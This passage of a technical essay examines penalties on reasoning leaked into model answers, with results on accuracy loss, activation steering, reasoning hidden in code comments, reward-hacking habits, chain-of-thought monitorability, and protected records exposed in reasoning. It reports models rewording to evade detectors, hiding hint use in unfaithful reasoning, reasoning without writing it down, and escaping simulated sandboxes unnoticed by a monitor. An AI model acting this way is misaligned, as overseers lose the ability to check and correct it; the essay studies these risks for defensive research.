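| Correctness reward only | 77.89% | 79.59% |
| With the penalty | 76.02% | 78.89% |
| Share of the training gain given back | 91% | 24% |

Training on correctness alone raised the 4B model's accuracy by 2.06 points, but adding the penalty removed 1.87 points of that gain. The 8B model gained 2.88 points, of which the penalty removed 0.70. Anyone who compared the penalised 4B model only with the untrained one would see a small improvement and might conclude that the penalty did not reduce accuracy.

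The 91% figure depends heavily on one benchmark. On DocVQA, which asks questions about scanned documents, correctness-only training lowered the 4B model's accuracy from 84.12% to 75.96%. That drop shrinks the average gain, so the accuracy lost to the penalty looks larger as a share of it. Without DocVQA, the penalty removed 60% of the 4B model's gain and 28% of the 8B model's.

The penalty lowered scores mostly in mathematics, where the 4B model lost 2.95 of the 4.17 points it had gained and the 8B model lost 1.34 of 4.49. The largest drop was on WeMath, where the 4B model scored 91.99% after correctness-only training but 86.06% with the penalty, below its 88.35% before any training. On document reading, the 8B model scored slightly higher with the penalty (88.47% against 88.20%).

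The penalty also hurt accuracy less on PatternEval's own questions. Accuracy there was 0.75 points lower with the penalty at 4B and 0.14 points higher at 8B. Wang and colleagues base their statement that accuracy changed by less than one point on these figures, but it doesn't hold for the 4B model on the ten benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model often reaches the right answer by exploring, rambling and correcting itself, which the penalty discourages. They suggest a larger model loses less because it can more easily produce a short, orderly solution. This explanation fits the losses in mathematics, but the team didn't test it. The 4B model also trained for more steps, so the penalty had longer to affect it. Because the penalty covers four faults, the results don't show how much of the loss came from discouraging leakage. Finding that out would require a run that penalised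 only leakage.

### Adding and subtracting a leakage direction

In September 2026, Liu and Honavar published a causal audit of how much of the accuracy gained from training in non-thinking mode depends on a shift towards thinking mode. They tested this without a penalty, by changing the activations of finished models while the models wrote their answers and measuring the effect on accuracy.

They first had each untrained model answer 120 competition mathematics problems 16 times in each mode. They averaged the activations in layer 20 over all the tokens the model wrote with thinking on, and did the same with thinking off. The difference between the two averages is the leakage direction:

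$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{think}} - \bar{h}_{\text{direct}}$$

Unlike Zhu and colleagues' think direction, $v$ comes from two different sets of texts, so it also reflects differences in what the model writes in each mode.

To test whether this shift can raise accuracy by itself, they added a multiple of $v$ to the untrained model's activations at every token of its non-thinking answers:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha v$$

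When $\alpha$ is 1, the added amount equals the whole average gap between the modes. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking off | 17.8% | 4,268 |
| With $\alpha = 0.5$ | 23.1% | 4,940 |
| With $\alpha = 1$ | 33.5% | 6,850 |
| With $\alpha = 1.5$ | 43.5% | 10,773 |
| With $\alpha = 2$ | 45.1% | 14,587 |
| Best GRPO-trained version, thinking off | 47.2% | 9,293 |
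| Untrained, thinking on | 55.7% | 17,782 |

Adding the direction produced 93% of the best trained version's gain without changing any weights. But the trained version needed far fewer tokens for similar accuracy, so training had also made the reasoning more efficient.

Liu and Honavar also tried a direction that leads from non-thinking answers towards the clean solutions that the model writes after its thinking section. Adding this direction cut the average answer to 2,057 tokens and lowered accuracy to 15.9%. The model wrote more in the concise style of a finished solution but skipped the exploration that normally comes first. A penalty on style could have the same effect if the model has nowhere else to reason.

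The audit then reversed the experiment. For each trained version, Liu and Honavar measured how far training had moved the average non-thinking activations along $v$, as a fraction $d$ of the gap between the modes. They then subtracted that amount at every token:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - d\,v$$

This is meant to return the model's average position along $v$ to where it was before training, while leaving every other change in place. The share of the accuracy gain that disappears is the leakage ratio:

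$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{accuracy after subtraction}}{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{untrained accuracy}}$$

The best GRPO-trained Qwen3-8B fell from 47.2% to 34.9%. It lost 12.3 of the 29.4 points it had gained, which gives a leakage ratio of 42%.

| Model and training | Untrained | Trained | After subtraction | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO, 500 steps | 17.8% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% |
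| Qwen3-8B, GRPO, 200 steps | 17.8% | 44.7% | 31.5% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 17.8% | 41.7% | 26.7% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 17.8% | 33.1% | 21.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO, 450 steps | 16.0% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO, 200 steps | 16.0% | 41.4% | 28.4% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 16.0% | 40.8% | 26.1% | 59% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO, 500 steps | 18.0% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 52% |
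| MiniCPM4.1-8B, GRPO, 200 steps | 18.0% | 30.4% | 24.3% | 49% |

Subtraction removed an average of 54.5% of the gain across nine of the 15 trained versions that Liu and Honavar tested. These nine were the ones that improved substantially and moved towards thinking mode, so the average doesn't cover training that failed or worked in some other way.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a lot of leakage. The self-distilled model has the highest ratio, but subtraction removed 12.1 points, about the same as for the GRPO-trained model at the top of the table. The self-distilled model's ratio is higher because its total gain was only about half as large.

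### Whether subtraction simply damages the model

Changing activations can damage a model generally, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model depended on what the change removed. The best evidence against general damage comes from two of the other six versions, which training had made worse and moved away from thinking mode. Undoing their shift meant adding some of $v$, and accuracy rose by 1.7 points in each, whereas general damage should have lowered it.

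As a control, Liu and Honavar also subtracted the shift along the clean-solution direction. In MiniCPM4.1-8B, this shift was about half as large as the one along $v$, but removing it left accuracy roughly unchanged, going from 43.6% to 45.1%. The control is weak for the Qwen3 models because training had hardly moved them in that direction.

Subtraction did some damage by making models repeat themselves more. In the self-distilled Qwen3-8B, the share of answers with heavy repetition rose from 4.8% to 28.2%, so that model's ratio of 79% is the least certain. But when Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally, 91% of the overall loss in accuracy remained.

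The two halves of the audit also agree fairly well. Moving an untrained model forward by the distance training had moved it changed accuracy about as much as moving the trained model back, with an average difference of 2.6 points. The activation swaps by Zhu and colleagues are consistent with this.

### From activations to a penalty

Subtraction removed more than half of the accuracy gain and 63.8% of the increase in the rate of words typical of thinking mode. It also shortened answers in all nine versions. The questions that had improved most in training tended to lose the most, and they were also the ones where turning thinking on helped most. Much of the added deliberation therefore probably helped the model find or correct its answers and was not just a habit of style.

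Some of this text was unnecessary, because adding the direction to an untrained model produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many of these words per point of accuracy gained as training did. The audit's word list also includes "since" and "suppose", which are common in polished explanations, so a reader may not notice some of the useful text as leakage.

Subtracting an activation is a much blunter change than training with a penalty. It shifts the activations at every token by the same amount, and the finished model can't adapt. During training, the model is still rewarded for correctness while it is penalised for leaking, so it can learn to keep the useful steps and write them up as a tidy explanation. PatternRL's 8B model seems to have done something like this, since it leaked much less than its correctness-only counterpart and kept about three quarters of the accuracy gain.

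A penalty could also change the wording without changing the internal shift. The model would then reason as before, but in phrases the detector does not flag. Measuring the leakage direction in models trained with and without a penalty would show whether this happens, but apparently nobody has done so. The audit's 42–79% is thus evidence that leaked reasoning can be useful on competition mathematics, but it is a poor forecast of how much any particular penalty will reduce performance.

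### Reasoning in comments, tool calls and files

A model penalised for putting reasoning in its answer may also write that reasoning somewhere else. Code comments are convenient because the model can use them when it writes the next line of code, and they don't affect whether the program passes its tests.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a case from March 2026 in which Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2 model by reinforcement learning on software tasks. Cursor rewarded good coding style and communication, penalised poor tool calls, and watched for unexpected habits. The model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and it sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor mentions both habits as reasons for occasionally adding new rewards.

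This doesn't show that a leakage penalty pushed reasoning into comments. Cursor describes no penalty aimed specifically at leakage, doesn't report how often the comments appeared, and didn't compare runs with different rewards. Composer 2 may also have inherited the tendency from its base model, Kimi-K2.5, which was one of the models that leaked most on PatternEval with thinking off.

Cursor's length penalty is another possible cause. It depends on a weighted total of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tokens in the final message and several other quantities, but Cursor doesn't publish the weights. If a thinking token counted as 1 and a tool-call token as 0.5, moving 1,000 tokens of reasoning from the thinking section into a comment written through a tool call would lower the total by 500. With equal weights, the total would stay the same. Counting tokens everywhere the model can write is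 therefore a good precaution only if no place has a much lower weight than the others.

Models also reason in code comments when no penalty has been reported. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), which examines how coding agents behave in different languages, describes a Qwen model that wrote a 35-line Java solution with 3,439 lines of comments. A Gemma model spent two turns working out an algorithm in comments before writing any code. Models can also use files for reasoning. When asked for a program in OCaml, the Qwen model first spent 12 turns writing and testing one in Python. Without a control, finding reasoning in a penalised model's comments is therefore little evidence that the penalty caused it.

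Some developers deliberately use tool calls to carry useful reasoning. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) replaced written thoughts with a series of commands to a tool. Models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to use the extra steps to repair faulty Python code. The agent in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) has a "think" tool that only records a thought. Before a complicated action, the model is instructed to use it to list possible causes or fixes in three to five short bullets. A detector shouldn't treat text in such a tool as a leak, because the developer wants it there, but the same list inside a shell command could be one.

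To find out whether reasoning has moved, a developer can count tokens in each place for a penalised model and a control. Here is an invented result for a set of coding tasks:

| Average tokens per task | Correctness reward only | With a leakage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | 500 | 200 |
| Code comments | 100 | 340 |
| Notes in other tool calls | 150 | 190 |
| Total | 750 | 730 |

The final message shrank by 300 tokens, but other parts of the output grew by 280. Scoring only the message would show a large improvement, even though the user would receive code full of abandoned ideas and pay for nearly as many tokens.

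### Habits that replace the penalised one

Reasoning can also stay in the answer in different words. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, studied a similar problem in counselling replies and short stories. They trained a language model using rewards from a model of human preferences, and the language model learned habits that scored well without improving quality.

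Dynalize, the method from Baldo and colleagues, looks for new habits throughout training. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and may write a new penalty, which a judge then applies to every response. Without these penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% during training. With Dynalize, the habit grew the same way until a penalty explicitly named it.

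They also tried retraining the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that marked the known habits as worse. The language model still learned to exploit it, mostly through different habits. None of these habits was leaked reasoning, and a verifier is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences. But if leaked reasoning helps a model answer correctly, the correctness reward will keep reinforcing any form of it that the penalty misses. A fixed word list or set of judge's rules is therefore likely to become less reliable as training continues.

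### A test plan

No published test of a leakage penalty covers all of these risks. A developer could do so with seven checks.

1. **Correctness-only control.** Train a second model from the same starting point, with the same data and number of steps but without the penalty, and repeat both runs at least three times. The test set has to be large. At 76% accuracy, a difference of 1.9 points is only two standard errors with about 4,000 questions per model, and a difference of 0.7 points would need about 30,000. Comparing the models question by question on the same set lowers these numbers.

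2. **Both modes.** Test a hybrid model with thinking on as well as off, because both modes use the same weights. Wang and colleagues report no thinking-mode results after training. In Liu and Honavar's Qwen3-8B, GRPO in non-thinking mode moved the thinking-mode activations by only 10% of the gap between the modes, against 66% for the non-thinking ones. That is reassuring, but their training had no penalty. With thinking on, record leaks in the final answer and changes in the length of the thinking section.

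3. **Accuracy by difficulty.** Group the questions by how often the untrained model gets them right. If a fifth of the questions are hard and accuracy on those falls by 10 points, the overall average falls by only 2. Use one set of samples to form the groups and another to measure accuracy, since otherwise lucky and unlucky answers will distort the groups.

4. **Unseen topics.** Keep whole subjects, formats and languages out of training, then measure both accuracy and leakage on them. PatternRL's training data drew partly on WeMath, ChartQA and InfographicVQA, which also supplied three of the ten benchmarks. Its results therefore say less about unfamiliar material than the number of benchmarks suggests.

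5. **Reworded leakage.** Ask people who haven't seen the word list or the judge's rules to mark any passage that could go without losing a result, a reason or a warning. Give them answers from several points in training, mixed with answers from the control. If they mark as much text in the penalised model's answers while the detector's count falls, the model has learned to avoid the detector.

6. **Comments and tool arguments.** Count tokens in every place the model can write, including files it creates and later deletes. If comments have grown, run the model again while preventing it from writing them. A fall in accuracy would suggest that it was using them to reason. Deleting the comments afterwards wouldn't test this, because the model would already have used them.

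7. **Loss of useful explanation.** Include requests for proofs, lessons and reasons, and have readers compare answers from the two models without knowing which is which. Compare only pairs in which both answers are correct, so that accuracy doesn't decide the result. Check separately whether the penalised model still admits doubt when it is likely to be wrong. Then plant an error in some of the explanations and see whether readers find it as often as they do in the control's.

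## Keeping the thinking section readable while penalising the answer

When a model answers with thinking on, the reasoning that a penalty removes from the answer can move into the thinking section, which is usually the best place for it for people who check the model's work. Suppose a coding assistant writes a script to move a shop's database to a new server. Its thinking section ends with "Back up the tables first, then copy them." Its final answer begins with "This script backs up the tables. Wait, the disk is too small for that, so I'll leave the backup out."

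The parser puts these two passages in different fields. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning field finds a plan to make a backup and never learns that the assistant dropped it. If the assistant had noticed the problem while thinking, the reviewer would find the whole decision there, in order. The assistant could then just warn the user in the final answer that the script makes no backup.

### What a clean boundary can and can't do

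The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can judge, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The thinking section is a valuable part of that evidence. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, looking for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning can be far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs.

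*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of how useful the reasoning is to a human reader. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow it, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed to produce its output. In the database example, the thinking section is legible but its coverage is poor because the last decision is missing. A clean boundary fixes this if the model moves the missing step into the thinking section, but not if it stops writing the step down.

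Keeping reasoning out of the final answer does not make the thinking section any more readable. A leakage detector checks only the final answer, so a model could fill its thinking section with private abbreviations and still receive the full reward. Bhambri and colleagues compared raw reasoning with short summaries and found that many people already struggle to follow the raw reasoning.

Reasoning can also be legible and seemingly complete but misleading. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. Some models switch to C but never mention the professor in their derivation. Reasoning is called faithful when it reflects what drove the answer, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats faithfulness as a separate property that its two measures don't capture. A tidy answer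 below an unfaithful derivation may even look more trustworthy than a messy one.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the thinking tokens

With ordinary GRPO, a leakage penalty changes the thinking section even when the detector runs only on the final answer, because a rollout's single advantage applies to all its tokens.

The loss that Kojic and colleagues write out for Mellum2 makes this easy to see. Every valid token counts equally, apart from a correction that drops tokens whose probability differs too much between the training and sampling software. At the first update after sampling, before clipping has any effect, and leaving that correction aside, rollout $i$ pushes the model's weights in the direction

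$$A_i\left(\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{thinking}}\nabla\log p(y_{i,t})\;+\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{answer}}\nabla\log p(y_{i,t})\right)$$

Here $p(y_{i,t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given the text before it, and $\nabla\log p(y_{i,t})$ is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. The same $A_i$ multiplies both sums.

For an invented example, take four correct rollouts, of which one leaks and loses 0.05. Mellum2 subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, so the leaking rollout gets an advantage of −0.05 and each clean one gets about +0.017. If the leaking rollout has 4,000 thinking tokens and 200 answer tokens, about 95% of the tokens that training makes less likely are in the thinking section, which the detector never read. (That doesn't mean 95% of the change in the weights comes from them, because some tokens have much larger gradients than others.)

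Much of this pressure may cancel out. If leaks are equally likely after every kind of thinking, training discourages a given style of thinking when the answer leaks and encourages it when the answer doesn't, and these effects average to zero over many rollouts. But leaks are probably more common after some kinds of thinking than others. Suppose half of a model's thinking sections are full of false starts and half are orderly. All the answers are correct, but 30% leak after false starts and 10% leak after orderly thinking. The average rewards are then 0.985 and 0.995, so training favours orderly thinking.

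If penalising the answer also makes the thinking section more orderly, the thinking will be easier to read. But it could also lose a record of the model's doubts that a monitor would have wanted, or working that helps on harder questions. The developer didn't choose either outcome and couldn't tell from a leakage rate which one had occurred.

A developer can block the direct route by calculating two advantages, one from correctness and one from leakage, and applying the second only to the answer:

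$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{correct}}+m_{i,t}\,A_i^{\text{leak}}$$

The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens in the final answer and 0 for tokens in the thinking section. In the example with four correct rollouts, the correctness advantage is zero, so the thinking tokens have zero advantage, while the leaking answer's tokens still get −0.05. This works best without dividing by the standard deviation, because that division would again exaggerate a small deduction.

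Some models may leak reasoning because they close the thinking section too early. A penalty that masks the whole thinking section can't directly teach them to think a little longer, because the mistake comes before the answer starts. Including the closing tag among the penalised tokens might help, although nobody seems to have tried it.

Even with a mask, penalising the answer may also affect the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model can use some of the same weights to produce both.

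We don't know how strong this effect would be, because the published leakage penalties don't test it. PatternRL's models answered without a thinking section. JetBrains trained Mellum2's Instruct and Thinking models in separate reinforcement learning runs. Kojic and colleagues say the two never share weights, so the Instruct model's penalty couldn't affect the Thinking model. Separate models are the safest option for anyone able to train both, but that option isn't available for a hybrid reasoning model.

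An incident at OpenAI gives some reassurance. The company accidentally let the reasoning itself affect rewards during some of its reinforcement learning, which is more direct pressure than a penalty on the answer. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. But the finding covers particular models and rewards, and a long training run with a strong leakage penalty could turn out differently.

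### Length penalties and the hint test

Length penalties are the closest well-studied case, since they also reward a model for writing less while the developer hopes the reasoning stays informative. Their effect on faithfulness depends a lot on how researchers measure faithfulness.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* reported that a length penalty made models less faithful. It used the hint test and searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". However, a model can mention the hint without admitting that it influenced the answer. For example, it can write that the professor favours C but that it must work the problem out independently, and then choose C anyway.

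Later experiments used a judge that counted reasoning as faithful only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems, using a variant of GRPO with a length penalty of the same form as ARLCP's. The penalty applied only to correct responses and was based on the combined length of the thinking and the answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model in a similar way, then gave both models 5,000 questions with hints. Among the answers that switched to the hinted option, the share with faithful reasoning rose as the penalty got stronger.

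The increase in faithfulness could have come from the penalty producing more short responses, if short responses were already more faithful. To test this, the experimenters took the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness at each length and calculated what the new mix of lengths would give. With the strongest penalty, the change in length left about 59% of the increase unexplained. The trained model was also more likely to admit to using the hint when asked afterwards, if its reasoning had mentioned the hint.

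The two results conflict less than they seem to. When the experimenters used the original word search, they reproduced the earlier paper's figures on all but one version of the models. Moving the hint to another part of the prompt also changed the rates considerably. Anyone testing a leakage penalty this way should therefore fix the hint's position and the definition of faithfulness before training starts.

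Shortening the reasoning lowered accuracy on another task. The experimenters asked Qwen3-4B to count the spelling mistakes in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained only one. The original model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. With the length penalty, the reasoning was easy to follow, but accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong answers, the model had checked whole paragraphs at once and found nothing. With 100 attempts per model, the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

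Compression can also make reasoning less useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. To counter this, they add a training stage that rewards reasoning roughly according to how much it helps predict the model's own output. Monitorability improved in all three models.

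This reward needs no monitor, so the model can't learn to fool one. It could in principle be combined with a leakage penalty, which would keep reasoning out of the answer while the reward kept the thinking section informative. The combination would need testing, because a model might make its thinking section predictive just by drafting the final answer there. A monitor could then see what the model was about to say, but little of the reasoning behind it.

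### Losing the thinking section in fine-tuning

Training a model on examples of clean answers can make it stop producing a thinking section. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each example answer contained an explanation and a result but no thinking section. A developer trying to remove leakage would choose polished answers like these.

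They tested the models every 100 training steps on chemistry, school mathematics and programming, with 256 questions from each. They sorted the thinking sections into four groups:

| Thinking section | What the output contains |
|---|---|
| Valid | Complete reasoning that software can separate from the answer |
| Empty | Thinking tags with nothing between them |
| Missing | No thinking section that software can extract |
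| Truncated | Reasoning that starts but has no proper end |

Ordinary fine-tuning could quickly reduce the share of valid thinking sections, and the problem was often hard to see from accuracy alone. In several cases, the models remained accurate when they did think but thought much less often.

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 200 questions. It writes a valid thinking section for 50 of them and gets 40 right (80%). It skips thinking on the other 150 and gets 90 right (60%). A developer who sees only the overall accuracy of 65% might conclude that the model reasons worse than before, when it has mostly stopped writing out its reasoning.

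A model trained on examples that go straight to the answer learns to do the same, because this reduces its loss. Twist and colleagues found that masking the loss substantially reduced the problem. The mask excludes the part of each example where reasoning is absent, so training doesn't directly reward the model for skipping reasoning. This needs no new reasoning examples from a larger model.

The four groups describe only structure, so a valid thinking section can still be wrong or unfaithful. But the check takes little compute and needs no judge, so it is worth running after any training meant to remove leakage, including preference training on replies written with thinking off. A hybrid reasoning model should produce an empty thinking section when the user has turned thinking off. If empty sections become common with thinking on, the training has damaged the thinking mode, which it was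 supposed to leave unchanged.

### How monitorable the newest models are

Thinking sections are also becoming less dependable records for reasons other than leakage. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

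One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote out no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and the model itself may take far less.

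Models also have little control over what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this as reassuring, since a model that can't steer its reasoning will find it harder to hide things from a monitor. When AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

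OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, November 2026) investigates the causes of both changes. Models that predict text better after pretraining are also better at reasoning without writing it down, and some architectural changes improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent.

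These trends across advanced models are not evidence about leakage penalties, but they do affect how a developer should interpret the results of one. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, it can satisfy the penalty by leaving the working out of both the answer and the thinking section. The answer would be clean and correct, but a monitor would have no reasoning to check. A fall in leakage is therefore more reassuring if the thinking section still contains the steps that used to leak.

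Monitoring a model's actions can't yet make up for being unable to read its reasoning. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off, but the model still refused in 64% of all its test runs. The 45% figure excludes those refusals. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

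### Private data in the thinking section

The reply about the £240 coat began with a leaked note not to mention the staff discount. Moving that note to the thinking section would improve the reply, but it wouldn't keep the discount secret from anyone who can read the thinking. Some products display the thinking, logs may store it, and some programming interfaces send it back to the model on the next turn.

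*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) measured this risk with invented personal records. Each model played an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or tax office. Its system prompt contained the records of three people and a rule against giving the logged-in user anyone else's data. No filter or access control enforced the rule. The user asked for another person's details, sometimes directly and sometimes by giving a wrong number and asking the assistant to correct it.

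With thinking on, between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, disclosed protected information only in the reasoning. Checking only the final answers would have missed all of these disclosures. Turning thinking on for Qwen3-8B reduced the share of replies with disclosures in the answer from 55% to 42%, but another 23% disclosed something only in the thinking section, so the total rose to 65%. The larger Olmo 3.1 Think rarely disclosed anything in its answers, yet 50% of its replies exposed a protected record in either the reasoning or the answer.

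Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them. Even when users asked about something unrelated to personal data, Olmo 3 7B Think copied protected records into its reasoning in up to 32% of replies.

Private data in the thinking section can appear in a later answer. Otroshi Shahreza kept the first reply's reasoning in the conversation, removed the other person's record from the system prompt, and asked the assistant what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations. A developer who moves reasoning out of the answer should therefore restrict access to the thinking section as strictly as access to the records, and remove private details before passing old reasoning back to the model.
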